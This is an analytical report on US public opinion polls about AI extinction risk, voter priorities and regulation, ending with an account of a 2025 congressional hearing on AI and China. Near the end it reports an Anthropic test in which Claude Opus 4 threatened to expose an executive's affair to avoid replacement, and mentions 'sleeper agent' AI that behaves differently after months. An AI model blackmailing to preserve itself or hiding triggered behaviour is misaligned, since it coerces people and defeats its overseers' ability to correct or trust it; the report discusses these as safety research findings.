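In recent polls, frequent users are more optimistic about AI than other people. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users told YouGov that AI would have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, compared with 26% and 47% of all adults. Civiqs (2025) also found highly positive opinions among the most frequent users, and in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey heavy users were the least pessimistic about the country's future.

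A person can expect AI to do society a great deal of good and still fear a small chance that it causes extinction. YouGov's June 2025 article does not break down concern about extinction by AI use. The nearest recent comparison covers overall worry about AI. In summer 2026, 48% of people who use AI daily told Rutgers researchers they were worried about it, compared with half of all adults.

The group of people who use AI has changed. By August 2026, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 31% of employed adults said their job required it. People who use AI because their job requires it probably differ from those who tried ChatGPT in its first few months.

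The age gap in worry about extinction had also nearly disappeared by spring 2026, so age could no longer explain any large gap that remains between users and non-users. Other worries still differ by age. In May, YouGov (2026) found that younger adults were less concerned than older adults about the pace of AI development but more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs their families depend on.

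Comparisons between countries can mislead. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. The fearful people in those countries may not be the ones using AI, and wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

### Hearing the argument

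Hearing the case for AGI risk may change people's minds more than using a chatbot does. At the Harvard book talk that Kestin and Soares studied, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

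Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well and people who did not gave similar estimates. Afterward, the newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with its co-author. The study had no control group, and Kestin and Soares did not report whether the newcomers still held their new opinions a month later.

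## Why do so few voters who expect catastrophe treat it as a priority?

Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 American registered voters. Jain, its director of political data, found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters did the first but not the second. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

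| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not think it likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Of the voters who expect extinction, 93% (25 out of 27) leave AI out of their top two issues. Only a third of the voters who prioritise AI (2 out of 6) expect extinction, so most of them must rank it highly for other reasons, such as jobs or children's safety.

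Expecting extinction hardly seems to affect whether people treat AI as a priority. AI is a top-two issue for about 7% of the people who expect extinction and about 5% of everyone else. If the two opinions were unrelated, 27% of the 6% of voters who rank AI that highly would also expect extinction. That is 1.6% of all voters, and the actual figure is 2%.

That 2% is a small difference between two rounded numbers, so it could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Rounding has little effect on the 93%, which could only be between 89% and 96%. The "third" is much less certain and could be anywhere from 15% to 55%, or from 23% to 45% if the quarter is exact, as The Argument says. Sampling error adds several more points of uncertainty, since only about 180 people in the poll put AI in their top two.

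The Argument's headline says these voters "don't care", which is too harsh because the description would also cover someone who ranked AI third, behind the rent and a parent's hospital bills.

### How AI ranks in other polls

Other polls from 2026 give AI an equally low priority or a lower one.

| Source | Question | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Most important problem facing the country, open-ended | Monthly, January–September | 1% or less |
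| Navigator Research | Top priority for Congress, one answer | May 5–14 | 1% |
| Jain | Top two issues | May 29–June 3 | 6% |
| Punchbowl News | Congressional staff's guess at voters' top three | April | 6% |

The first row comes from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running series of telephone polls. It has no separate category for AI, so the figure is for "advancement of computers/technology". In July, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, and less than half a percent, or fewer than six people, gave an answer in that category. Gallup might count an answer like "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment instead. But even if we counted every answer about unemployment as an answer about AI, the total would not have passed about 4% in any month.

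For *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff what would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living.

How pollsters ask about priorities changes the numbers for any issue. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in October called the economy very important to their vote. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that 48% picked the cost of living as their top issue just before the election. But when Gallup offered no list in September, only 13% named the cost of living. AI's 6% and 1% are therefore compatible.

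Climate change is a low priority for Americans too. When Gallup asked them to name the country's biggest problem, its category for the environment, pollution and climate change also got 1% or less in every month from January to September 2026, although 34% of Americans told YouGov in August 2025 that climate change was among the most likely causes of human extinction. People mostly name the government (30% in September), the economy or immigration. Much of the gap between expecting a catastrophe and prioritising it may have nothing to do with what people think about AI.

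AI ranks low outside the United States too. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

### Does the danger seem too remote?

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. As evidence, The Argument points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This fits the explanation, but Americans were arguing about factory robots long before ChatGPT, and two industries are limited evidence.

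A better-supported explanation is that many of these voters think the catastrophe is far off. The Argument's question, as reported, had no deadline. When Rethink Priorities set deadlines, far fewer Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years than within 50. A voter who expects catastrophe in 2070 has an obvious reason to put this year's prices first. Rethink Priorities did not ask the same people to rank political issues, so we don't know whether those who expect extinction soon give AI a higher priority.

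Even a danger as personal as losing a job may not become a priority. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers in Gallup's annual survey worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Yet in September, unemployment and technology each got only 1% in Gallup's open-ended question. Many of those workers may think the loss is still years away, or may worry more about today's grocery prices.

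### Exponential growth and fear of death

Trippenbach and colleagues offer two further psychological explanations. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of those tasks doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, it could do tasks that take a person 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Someone who expected the length to grow by one hour every six months would predict 11 hours.

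Experiments going back to the 1970s have found that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this bias shapes opinion on AI risk, and it doesn't fit very well with what Americans say about AI's future. People with the bias still expect some growth, whereas YouGov's respondents expected AI to make little progress at professional tasks in ten years.

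The bias also better explains why people doubt the danger than why people who already think extinction is likely don't prioritise it. It could affect the second group only by making the danger seem further away than it is.

The other explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists proposed in the 1980s, people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they ignore or reject the message that reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets people's attention but then triggers this reaction.

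Nobody has tested this explanation for AI, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and some of their own examples count against it. Web searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and far exceeded searches for "AI extinction". People were evidently willing to look up a story about death. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, also influenced public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that people's response depends on whether they can picture the danger rather than on whether it involves death.

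### Do voters feel powerless?

People who think nobody can control AI may see little point in voting on it. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In a July Pew survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who want to prevent a catastrophe but see no difference between the candidates on AI have good reason to vote on another issue, such as health care.

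This evidence is indirect because it shows distrust among the general public, not specifically among people who expect extinction. Distrust also doesn't stop people from naming a problem. In Gallup's series, the specific problem people name most often, month after month, is the government and poor leadership, and most people who give that answer presumably have little faith in the government. Feeling powerless is therefore more likely to stop people from voting on the issue of AI than from calling it important.

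### Did voters mean what they told the pollster?

Some of the 27% may have picked "likely" without much thought. The Yahoo/YouGov survey gives some direct evidence of such shallow answers, since majorities agreed with predictions that are hard to reconcile. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, sees the same problem with policy questions. Voters say they would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm, but few have considered whether it would pay $15,000 or $50,000.

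Shallow answers can account for only part of the gap. If half of the 27% didn't mean their answer, and everyone who also prioritised AI was sincere, the sincere group would be 13.5% of voters, and 85% of them would still leave AI out of their top two. If only one in five of the 27% meant it, 63% of that smaller group would still leave AI out.

### What people think chatbots do

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed their published data. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 28% knew that a chatbot produces its answer by guessing which words come next. More (45%) believed it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each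 reply.

Using AI regularly doesn't seem to correct these mistakes. Among regular users, 27% knew that AI predicts words, and 44% believed that it uses a database. Of all respondents, 51% knew that "hallucination" means that AI makes things up. Non-users did slightly better than users, at 52% to 49%, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Someone who pictures a chatbot as a database may find it hard to imagine its successors pursuing their own goals, because a database has none, and this misunderstanding could make extinction sound like science fiction. But knowing that chatbots predict words could have the same effect, since people who dismiss the danger often say that chatbots *only* predict words. Mishra's analysis doesn't connect knowledge with belief in extinction or with political priorities. And voters who already think extinction is likely have overcome the misunderstanding,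 if they ever had it.

### A test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran an experiment to test which messages about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans through five online panels and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

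Each respondent saw four of the 18 messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Respondents did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling scores about zero.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by the three messages about children, which did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to reject the other three themes, and existential risk came last.

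The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups and came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Some results also complicate the theory that people respond to what affects them personally. People aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though few of them probably have much of their careers left. Among people without children, children were the second most popular theme. These respondents may have been thinking of their grandchildren or other people's families, but that would mean a message doesn't have to be about the reader's own life, and it may be enough that the harm is easy to imagine.

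The test also doesn't show that extinction messages fail to persuade, because it only ranks messages against each other. The lowest-ranked message could still have persuaded some people, and the top-ranked one might have persuaded very few. Respondents said what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

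Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. A single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme, whose other two messages averaged about zero. One badly written message could likewise have lowered the average for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited number of messages and call for more trials.

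The four authors' employers have an interest in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier research had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the other two work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The paper recommends mobilising people around everyday harms and then using that pressure to pass laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, and the test result supports that strategy. But all four take extinction from AI seriously, so they had no reason to want the subject to look foolish.

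### An hour on extinction at Harvard

Extinction looks like a more persuasive subject in the before-and-after survey at the Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 of them. Among those 89, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by just one. The average rose much less, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

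The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority had little room to grow and rose from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

If talk of extinction made most people defensive, we would expect more of the audience to lower their estimates. But people who avoid the subject probably didn't come, and the audience was already far more worried than the public. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about a global priority, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did.

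Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk annoyed them, the results from people who answered both surveys would exaggerate the talk's effect. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study. The question also included the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which may have raised people's estimates.

The Harvard survey and the message test are compatible. An extinction message could lose to a jobs message when people read a sentence of each, and listening to an hour of argument and counterargument could still change minds. But neither study measured whether people moved AI up their list of national issues. The Harvard audience could call extinction from AI a global priority without ranking any other issue lower, so some of them may belong with the 25% in The Argument's poll.

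### Would a crisis change voters' priorities?

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain and Demsas, worries that the public won't make AI a priority until there is a crisis. Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened.

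Priorities can change that fast. Gallup found that the share of Americans naming an economic issue as the country's most important problem rose from 16% in July 2007 to 86% in February 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis. But people lost jobs, homes and savings in that crisis. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, voters also knew who was responsible and which party to vote for if they objected. If an AI system caused a disaster, they might blame a company, a foreign government or a careless user, and half of them currently agree with neither party on AI.

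Smaller shocks have had less effect. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they jumped after coverage of Adam Raine's death. Yet in January 2026, fewer than 1 in 200 Americans named technology as the country's main problem. People who searched in August may have been briefly curious and forgotten the story by the new year.

The reports about rogue AI agents in summer 2026 were another test. Technology stood at 1% in Gallup's August and September polls, up from less than half a percent in the previous three months, but rounding and sampling error could easily produce a change that small. Gallup also began its September interviews on the first of the month, so many people would have answered before the warnings that filled the news in mid-September.

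Later polls still put AI well below other issues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought so in October. But at the end of the month, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). An Associated Press survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. These rankings rule out only a very large jump for AI, whose share could have doubled from 6% to 12% during the autumn without changing which issues came first.

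Even a large jump might not last. Four years after the end of *Roe*, Gallup found that 1% of Americans named abortion as the most important problem, the same share that named technology.

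## What do people want governments to do about superintelligence?

Far more Americans want limits on advanced AI than expect it to cause a catastrophe. At the start of June 2026, 27% of registered voters told The Argument that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. A week later, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation. Even if every voter who expects extinction wanted standards, they would be only about a third of those who want them.

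### Wanting safety tests without expecting disaster

These opinions are consistent. People buy smoke alarms for houses they don't expect to burn down, because an alarm is cheap and a fire would be terrible. Similarly, a safety rule is worth having if its drawbacks are smaller than the harm it guards against multiplied by how much it lowers the probability of that harm.

Suppose Carol, the invented payroll clerk, thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as waiting an extra year for better AI. For her, a rule that delays AI by a year is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 1,000. She puts that chance at one in twenty, so the rule needs to remove only a little over a fiftieth of the risk. A neighbour who puts the chance at one in 1,000 would want a year's delay only if it eliminated the risk, but might accept a safety test that takes a month.

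Many people who want limits may not be thinking of extinction. The standards that the AI Policy Institute described to voters would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons, and would also stop AI from evading human control. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, more adults chose misuse by people than autonomous agents as their greater concern. Most also distrusted the leaders of AI companies, which is a reason to want outside checks whichever danger worries them more.

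### Standards, a ban or no rules

The AI Policy Institute is a nonprofit that, in the words of Time, advocates for "a more cautious path" in AI development. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026, using opt-in web panels, and gave a margin of error of 4.2 points. The main questions offered three policies, two at a time:

- **No regulation:** people who use AI illegally are responsible for what they do, and the companies that make it face no extra rules.
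- **Standards:** companies must build safety measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control.
- **Temporary ban:** nobody may build AI more powerful than today's until research proves that it would be safe.

| Policies on offer | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
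| Standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Support for the ban falls by 42 points when the alternative changes from no regulation to standards. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no rules but did not choose it over standards. This is a sensible ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no rules last. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as more a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a call for prohibition, and the results support this interpretation.

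The wording favours standards, though. Only the description of standards lists dangers the policy would prevent, and the description of no regulation omits benefits such as faster medical research. A version that gave each policy one good argument might produce smaller margins, but it would probably not reverse a result of 78% to 8%.

Majorities of both parties chose standards in both pairings, but the parties differ more over a ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording and results. That 17-point gap is wider than the 11-point gap that the report calls the study's largest partisan gap. The report also has a chart headed "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" among Republicans, but the chart leaves out required government review, which 62%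 of Republicans preferred to voluntary review, and shared international standards, which 49% supported.

### From 82% to 21% for similar restrictions

When a poll asks only whether people support a policy, respondents have to decide for themselves what would happen without it, and many probably compare it with doing nothing. A forced-choice question specifies the alternative. This difference in wording explains much of the gap between the AI Policy Institute's result for a ban and other pollsters' results.

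In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal before Congress to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The question combined two policies, so voters who wanted a pause but not a permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The 68% is close to the 63% who chose the AI Policy Institute's ban over no regulation, as we would expect if most respondents compared the proposal with no action.

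Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that ran the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence at the end of September 2026. It defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at almost any task, including science, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. We can't tell from these figures how many voters hold both opinions. Some may oppose superintelligence because they expect it to take jobs, even if humans stay in control.

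The table compares these results with a question on the pace of development from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which offered respondents four options.

| What respondents endorsed | Type of question | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Agree or disagree | AI Policy Institute, June | 82% |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Support or oppose | Common Dreams, September | 68% |
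| A temporary ban on more powerful AI | Choice against no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 63% |
| Opposition to companies building superintelligence | Opinion on one proposal | Mousicos, September | 58% |
| A stop to developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | One of four options on pace | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 30% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI | Choice against standards | AI Policy Institute, June | 21% |

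The same people answered the questions in the first and last rows over the same two days. The two policies are similar, since both would allow more capable AI once someone had shown it was safe. At least 61% of voters agreed with the first statement but did not choose the ban over standards.

Some of them had good reasons. An AI system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, so the ban covers more systems. A voter might also think that standards to prevent AI from evading human control would meet the demand in the first row.

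Agreement bias probably accounts for some of the rest. Respondents saw the statement without any counterargument or mention of trade-offs. The AI Policy Institute presented two other statements in the same way. One was that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 86% agreed. The other was that there is "a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84% agreed. A voter who wants Congress to look into the matter but doubts that the risk is serious has no good answer to that statement. The AI Policy Institute describes its survey as free of "advocacy-push items", which is hard to reconcile with this wording.

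### Do counterarguments reduce support?

The AI Policy Institute also writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the three main pairings described the policies without giving arguments for or against them. Several of its other questions did include arguments, and these are a better test of whether people still support regulation after hearing criticism of it.

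One of these was about letting government experts test the most advanced models for national security risks before release. After reading that critics feared too much government influence over private companies and slower American development, 59% supported the policy and 23% opposed it. A formal safety review, which opponents said could create red tape and slow innovation, got 65% support and 19% opposition. When respondents saw no arguments, 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review. Since the policies differ, we can't calculate the arguments' effect, but they clearly didn't turn most voters against oversight.

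The least popular form of oversight was working with other countries on shared safety standards, with 55% in favour and 26% opposed. Respondents read an opposing argument that agreements could constrain American companies while China carried on without restrictions, and could give foreign governments a say. Either concern may explain why a third of Republicans opposed the idea.

When pollsters ask voters to choose between caution and a race with China, large majorities choose caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News they favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Time reports that in a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful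 AI first. The two sponsors have different politics but got similar results. However, "careful" is an attractive word, and neither pollster asked voters what they would do if caution meant that China got extremely powerful AI first.

### Slow down or stop?

More Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 30, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until the safety of powerful systems can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of two other options or had no opinion. CBS News found the same preference earlier that month.

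The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Careless respondents, a problem in opt-in panels, can't explain the result because the sample was random.

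The summer's reports of rogue agents don't seem to explain it either. In February, 63% of adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly, and another 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). That is 75% of those with an opinion, which is higher than the September figure.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed the idea. But many people already want AI to develop more slowly, and they would count a delay as a benefit rather than a sacrifice. A harder test of whether people would accept a sacrifice would include a loss that most want to avoid, such as a longer wait for new medical treatments.

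### Rules for today's products and for future systems

Americans want rules for the AI they already use about as much as they want rules for more advanced systems. In the AP-NORC poll, roughly 8 in 10 adults saw keeping AI under human control as a government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Fortune reports that about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. So respondents didn't rate every goal as important, but they also didn't have to choose between protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

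Other polls give similar figures for the two kinds of rules. In March 2026, 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% a year earlier, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Rutgers researchers found that 59% of adults wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of the particular requirements the researchers asked about, such as making schools disclose when AI evaluates students. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between safety review of advanced models and helping American companies develop AI quickly, 69% chose review and 19% chose speed. The question mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which may be why support for review was ten points higher than support for strict regulation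 in the Rutgers survey.

Rules on future AI systems aren't much less popular than rules on current ones, which is surprising because far more people worry about AI replacing jobs than about it ending the human race. The most likely reason is that pollsters describe rules on future systems as protection against weapons and loss of human oversight, which worry almost as many people as job losses do. The two kinds of rules also overlap, since a safety test for "the most advanced models" would apply to the next version of a chatbot that millions of people use.

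Local data centres are one present-day issue on which support for a ban holds up better. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they would allow a data centre in their area, again changing the alternative:

- Against a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose a ban.
- Against a data centre whose AI systems had guardrails, 38% did.

When respondents could choose guardrails instead, the ban on data centres kept two-thirds of its support, while the ban on more powerful AI kept one-third. People may feel more strongly about a data centre near their home than about an AI model that doesn't exist yet. But the guardrails covered issues such as safety, transparency and worker retraining, so people who objected to noise or higher electricity bills had no reason to change their answer.

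### Who should write the rules?

Americans overwhelmingly agree that AI needs rules, but they agree less on who should write them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The government was the choice of 54%, and 53% wanted companies to work together on a shared set. Only 16% would let each company write its own. The survey also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

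The AI Policy Institute found clearer support for government than Gallup did, with 62% choosing government-led standards and 24% choosing company-led ones. The question format probably explains much of the difference. Gallup let respondents choose both government and industry, whereas the AI Policy Institute made them pick one, and under its company-led option firms would check their own compliance.

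Most voters also want to let states regulate AI. Half would let them do so until Congress passes a federal law, another 20% would let states set their own rules regardless, and 16% would stop states from regulating it.

### A mandate or weak approval?

Campaigners can read these polls as a mandate for strict limits on advanced AI, but sceptics can reply that people approve of almost anything with "safety" in its name and would withdraw their support as soon as a rule disadvantaged them.

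The case that governments have a public mandate is strong if the mandate is for required testing and safety standards. Majorities support these in surveys by universities, news organisations and advocates, whether or not the questions include counterarguments. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% chose the strongest available answer, that it is *very* important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17% called it somewhat important.

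The evidence that people want to stop development is much weaker. In the two questions that offered a milder restriction as an alternative, 30% and 21% chose to stop. Voters prefer a pause and a ban to no action (68% support them), but many of those supporters might prefer a less drastic law.

The evidence is mixed on whether supporters change their minds easily. Support for federal oversight in the AI Policy Institute survey ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question, but supporters always outnumbered opponents by at least five to two. Young voters seem less settled. Among those aged 18 to 34, 77% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, but only 50% preferred required review of advanced models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Pollsters have not yet asked whether people would support any of these policies if it meant, for example, paying higher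 prices or losing their job, and a well-funded campaign against a real law would surely mention such a consequence.

The sceptics have a stronger case if "weak" means that people won't vote on the issue, since only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues around the time of the AI Policy Institute survey. Voters who wanted to reward a party for restraint would also have trouble choosing one. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

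## How do lawmakers distinguish general AI from today's systems?

Few members of Congress publicly distinguish AGI from today's AI. Those who talk about AGI mostly describe it as a prize in a race with China or as something people might lose control of. Many others discuss only the harms of AI already in use, and some politicians dismiss the fear of catastrophe outright.

The table gives an example of each position. It quotes the three members of Congress from the transcript of a June 25, 2025, hearing, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), and President Trump from ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

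| Position | Speaker | Date | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a set of present harms | Shontel Brown, Democrat, Ohio | June 25, 2025 | On AI and jobs: "who benefits, who gets left behind" |
| AGI as a prize in a race with China | Ritchie Torres, Democrat, New York | June 25, 2025 | "the first country to reach ASI will likely emerge as the superpower" |
| AGI as a possible loss of control | Jill Tokuda, Democrat, Hawaii | June 25, 2025 | Could a loss of control produce "an independent AGI or ASI actor"? |
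| Catastrophe as hype | President Donald Trump, Republican | September 14, 2026 | The idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" |

Trump only partly fits the last position, that AGI is hype. People who hold it usually doubt that companies can build AGI, whereas Trump dismissed the danger and has since repeated the view that the technology is "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". At the 2025 hearing, no member argued that AGI was impossible or far away.

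### *The Matrix* at a hearing about China

The House committee that held the hearing exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead in AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, then described a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager who talked of getting rid of his parents. He also showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and warned that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China.

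He introduced AGI with a film clip, which he said came from *The Matrix* and showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention".

Krishnamoorthi then switched to a different danger without saying so. He warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "surveil and suppress us at every turn". The army in the clip obeys nobody, but an AI system that China uses to spy on Americans is doing what its owners want. Export controls might help with Chinese surveillance, but they would do nothing about an American system that escaped control. Krishnamoorthi addressed that possibility a moment later, when he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until "we know it is safe". He also mentioned a bill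 he was drafting on AGI.

The witnesses separated the dangers more carefully. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States was in two races, a familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of a superintelligent system whichever country built it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished misuse of AI from actions by an AI system that its creators do not intend.

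As an example of unintended actions, Clark described a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment and that nobody had seen the behaviour in the real world.

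Five of the fourteen members who spoke at the hearing raised AGI, superintelligence or an AI system turning on its users. They were the Democrats Krishnamoorthi, Torres and Tokuda, and the Republicans Neal Dunn of Florida and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The other nine kept to subjects such as chip smuggling, energy, deepfakes, jobs and whether states should be allowed to regulate AI.

Dunn asked about the blackmail test, but he described the danger as a problem with his own computer, which he worried "could turn on me" and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act one way for six months and then another. Clark said yes, and that such a "sleeper agent" is very hard to detect. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

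Tokuda presented today's failures as early evidence of a larger problem with AGI. She said companies are still struggling to manage models that make things up and behave unpredictably, and that these are probably the simplest systems people will ever have to deal with. She also recognised that the danger doesn't depend on which country wins the race to AGI, asking about loss of control by any country, "including our own". Her time ran out before anyone could answer, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

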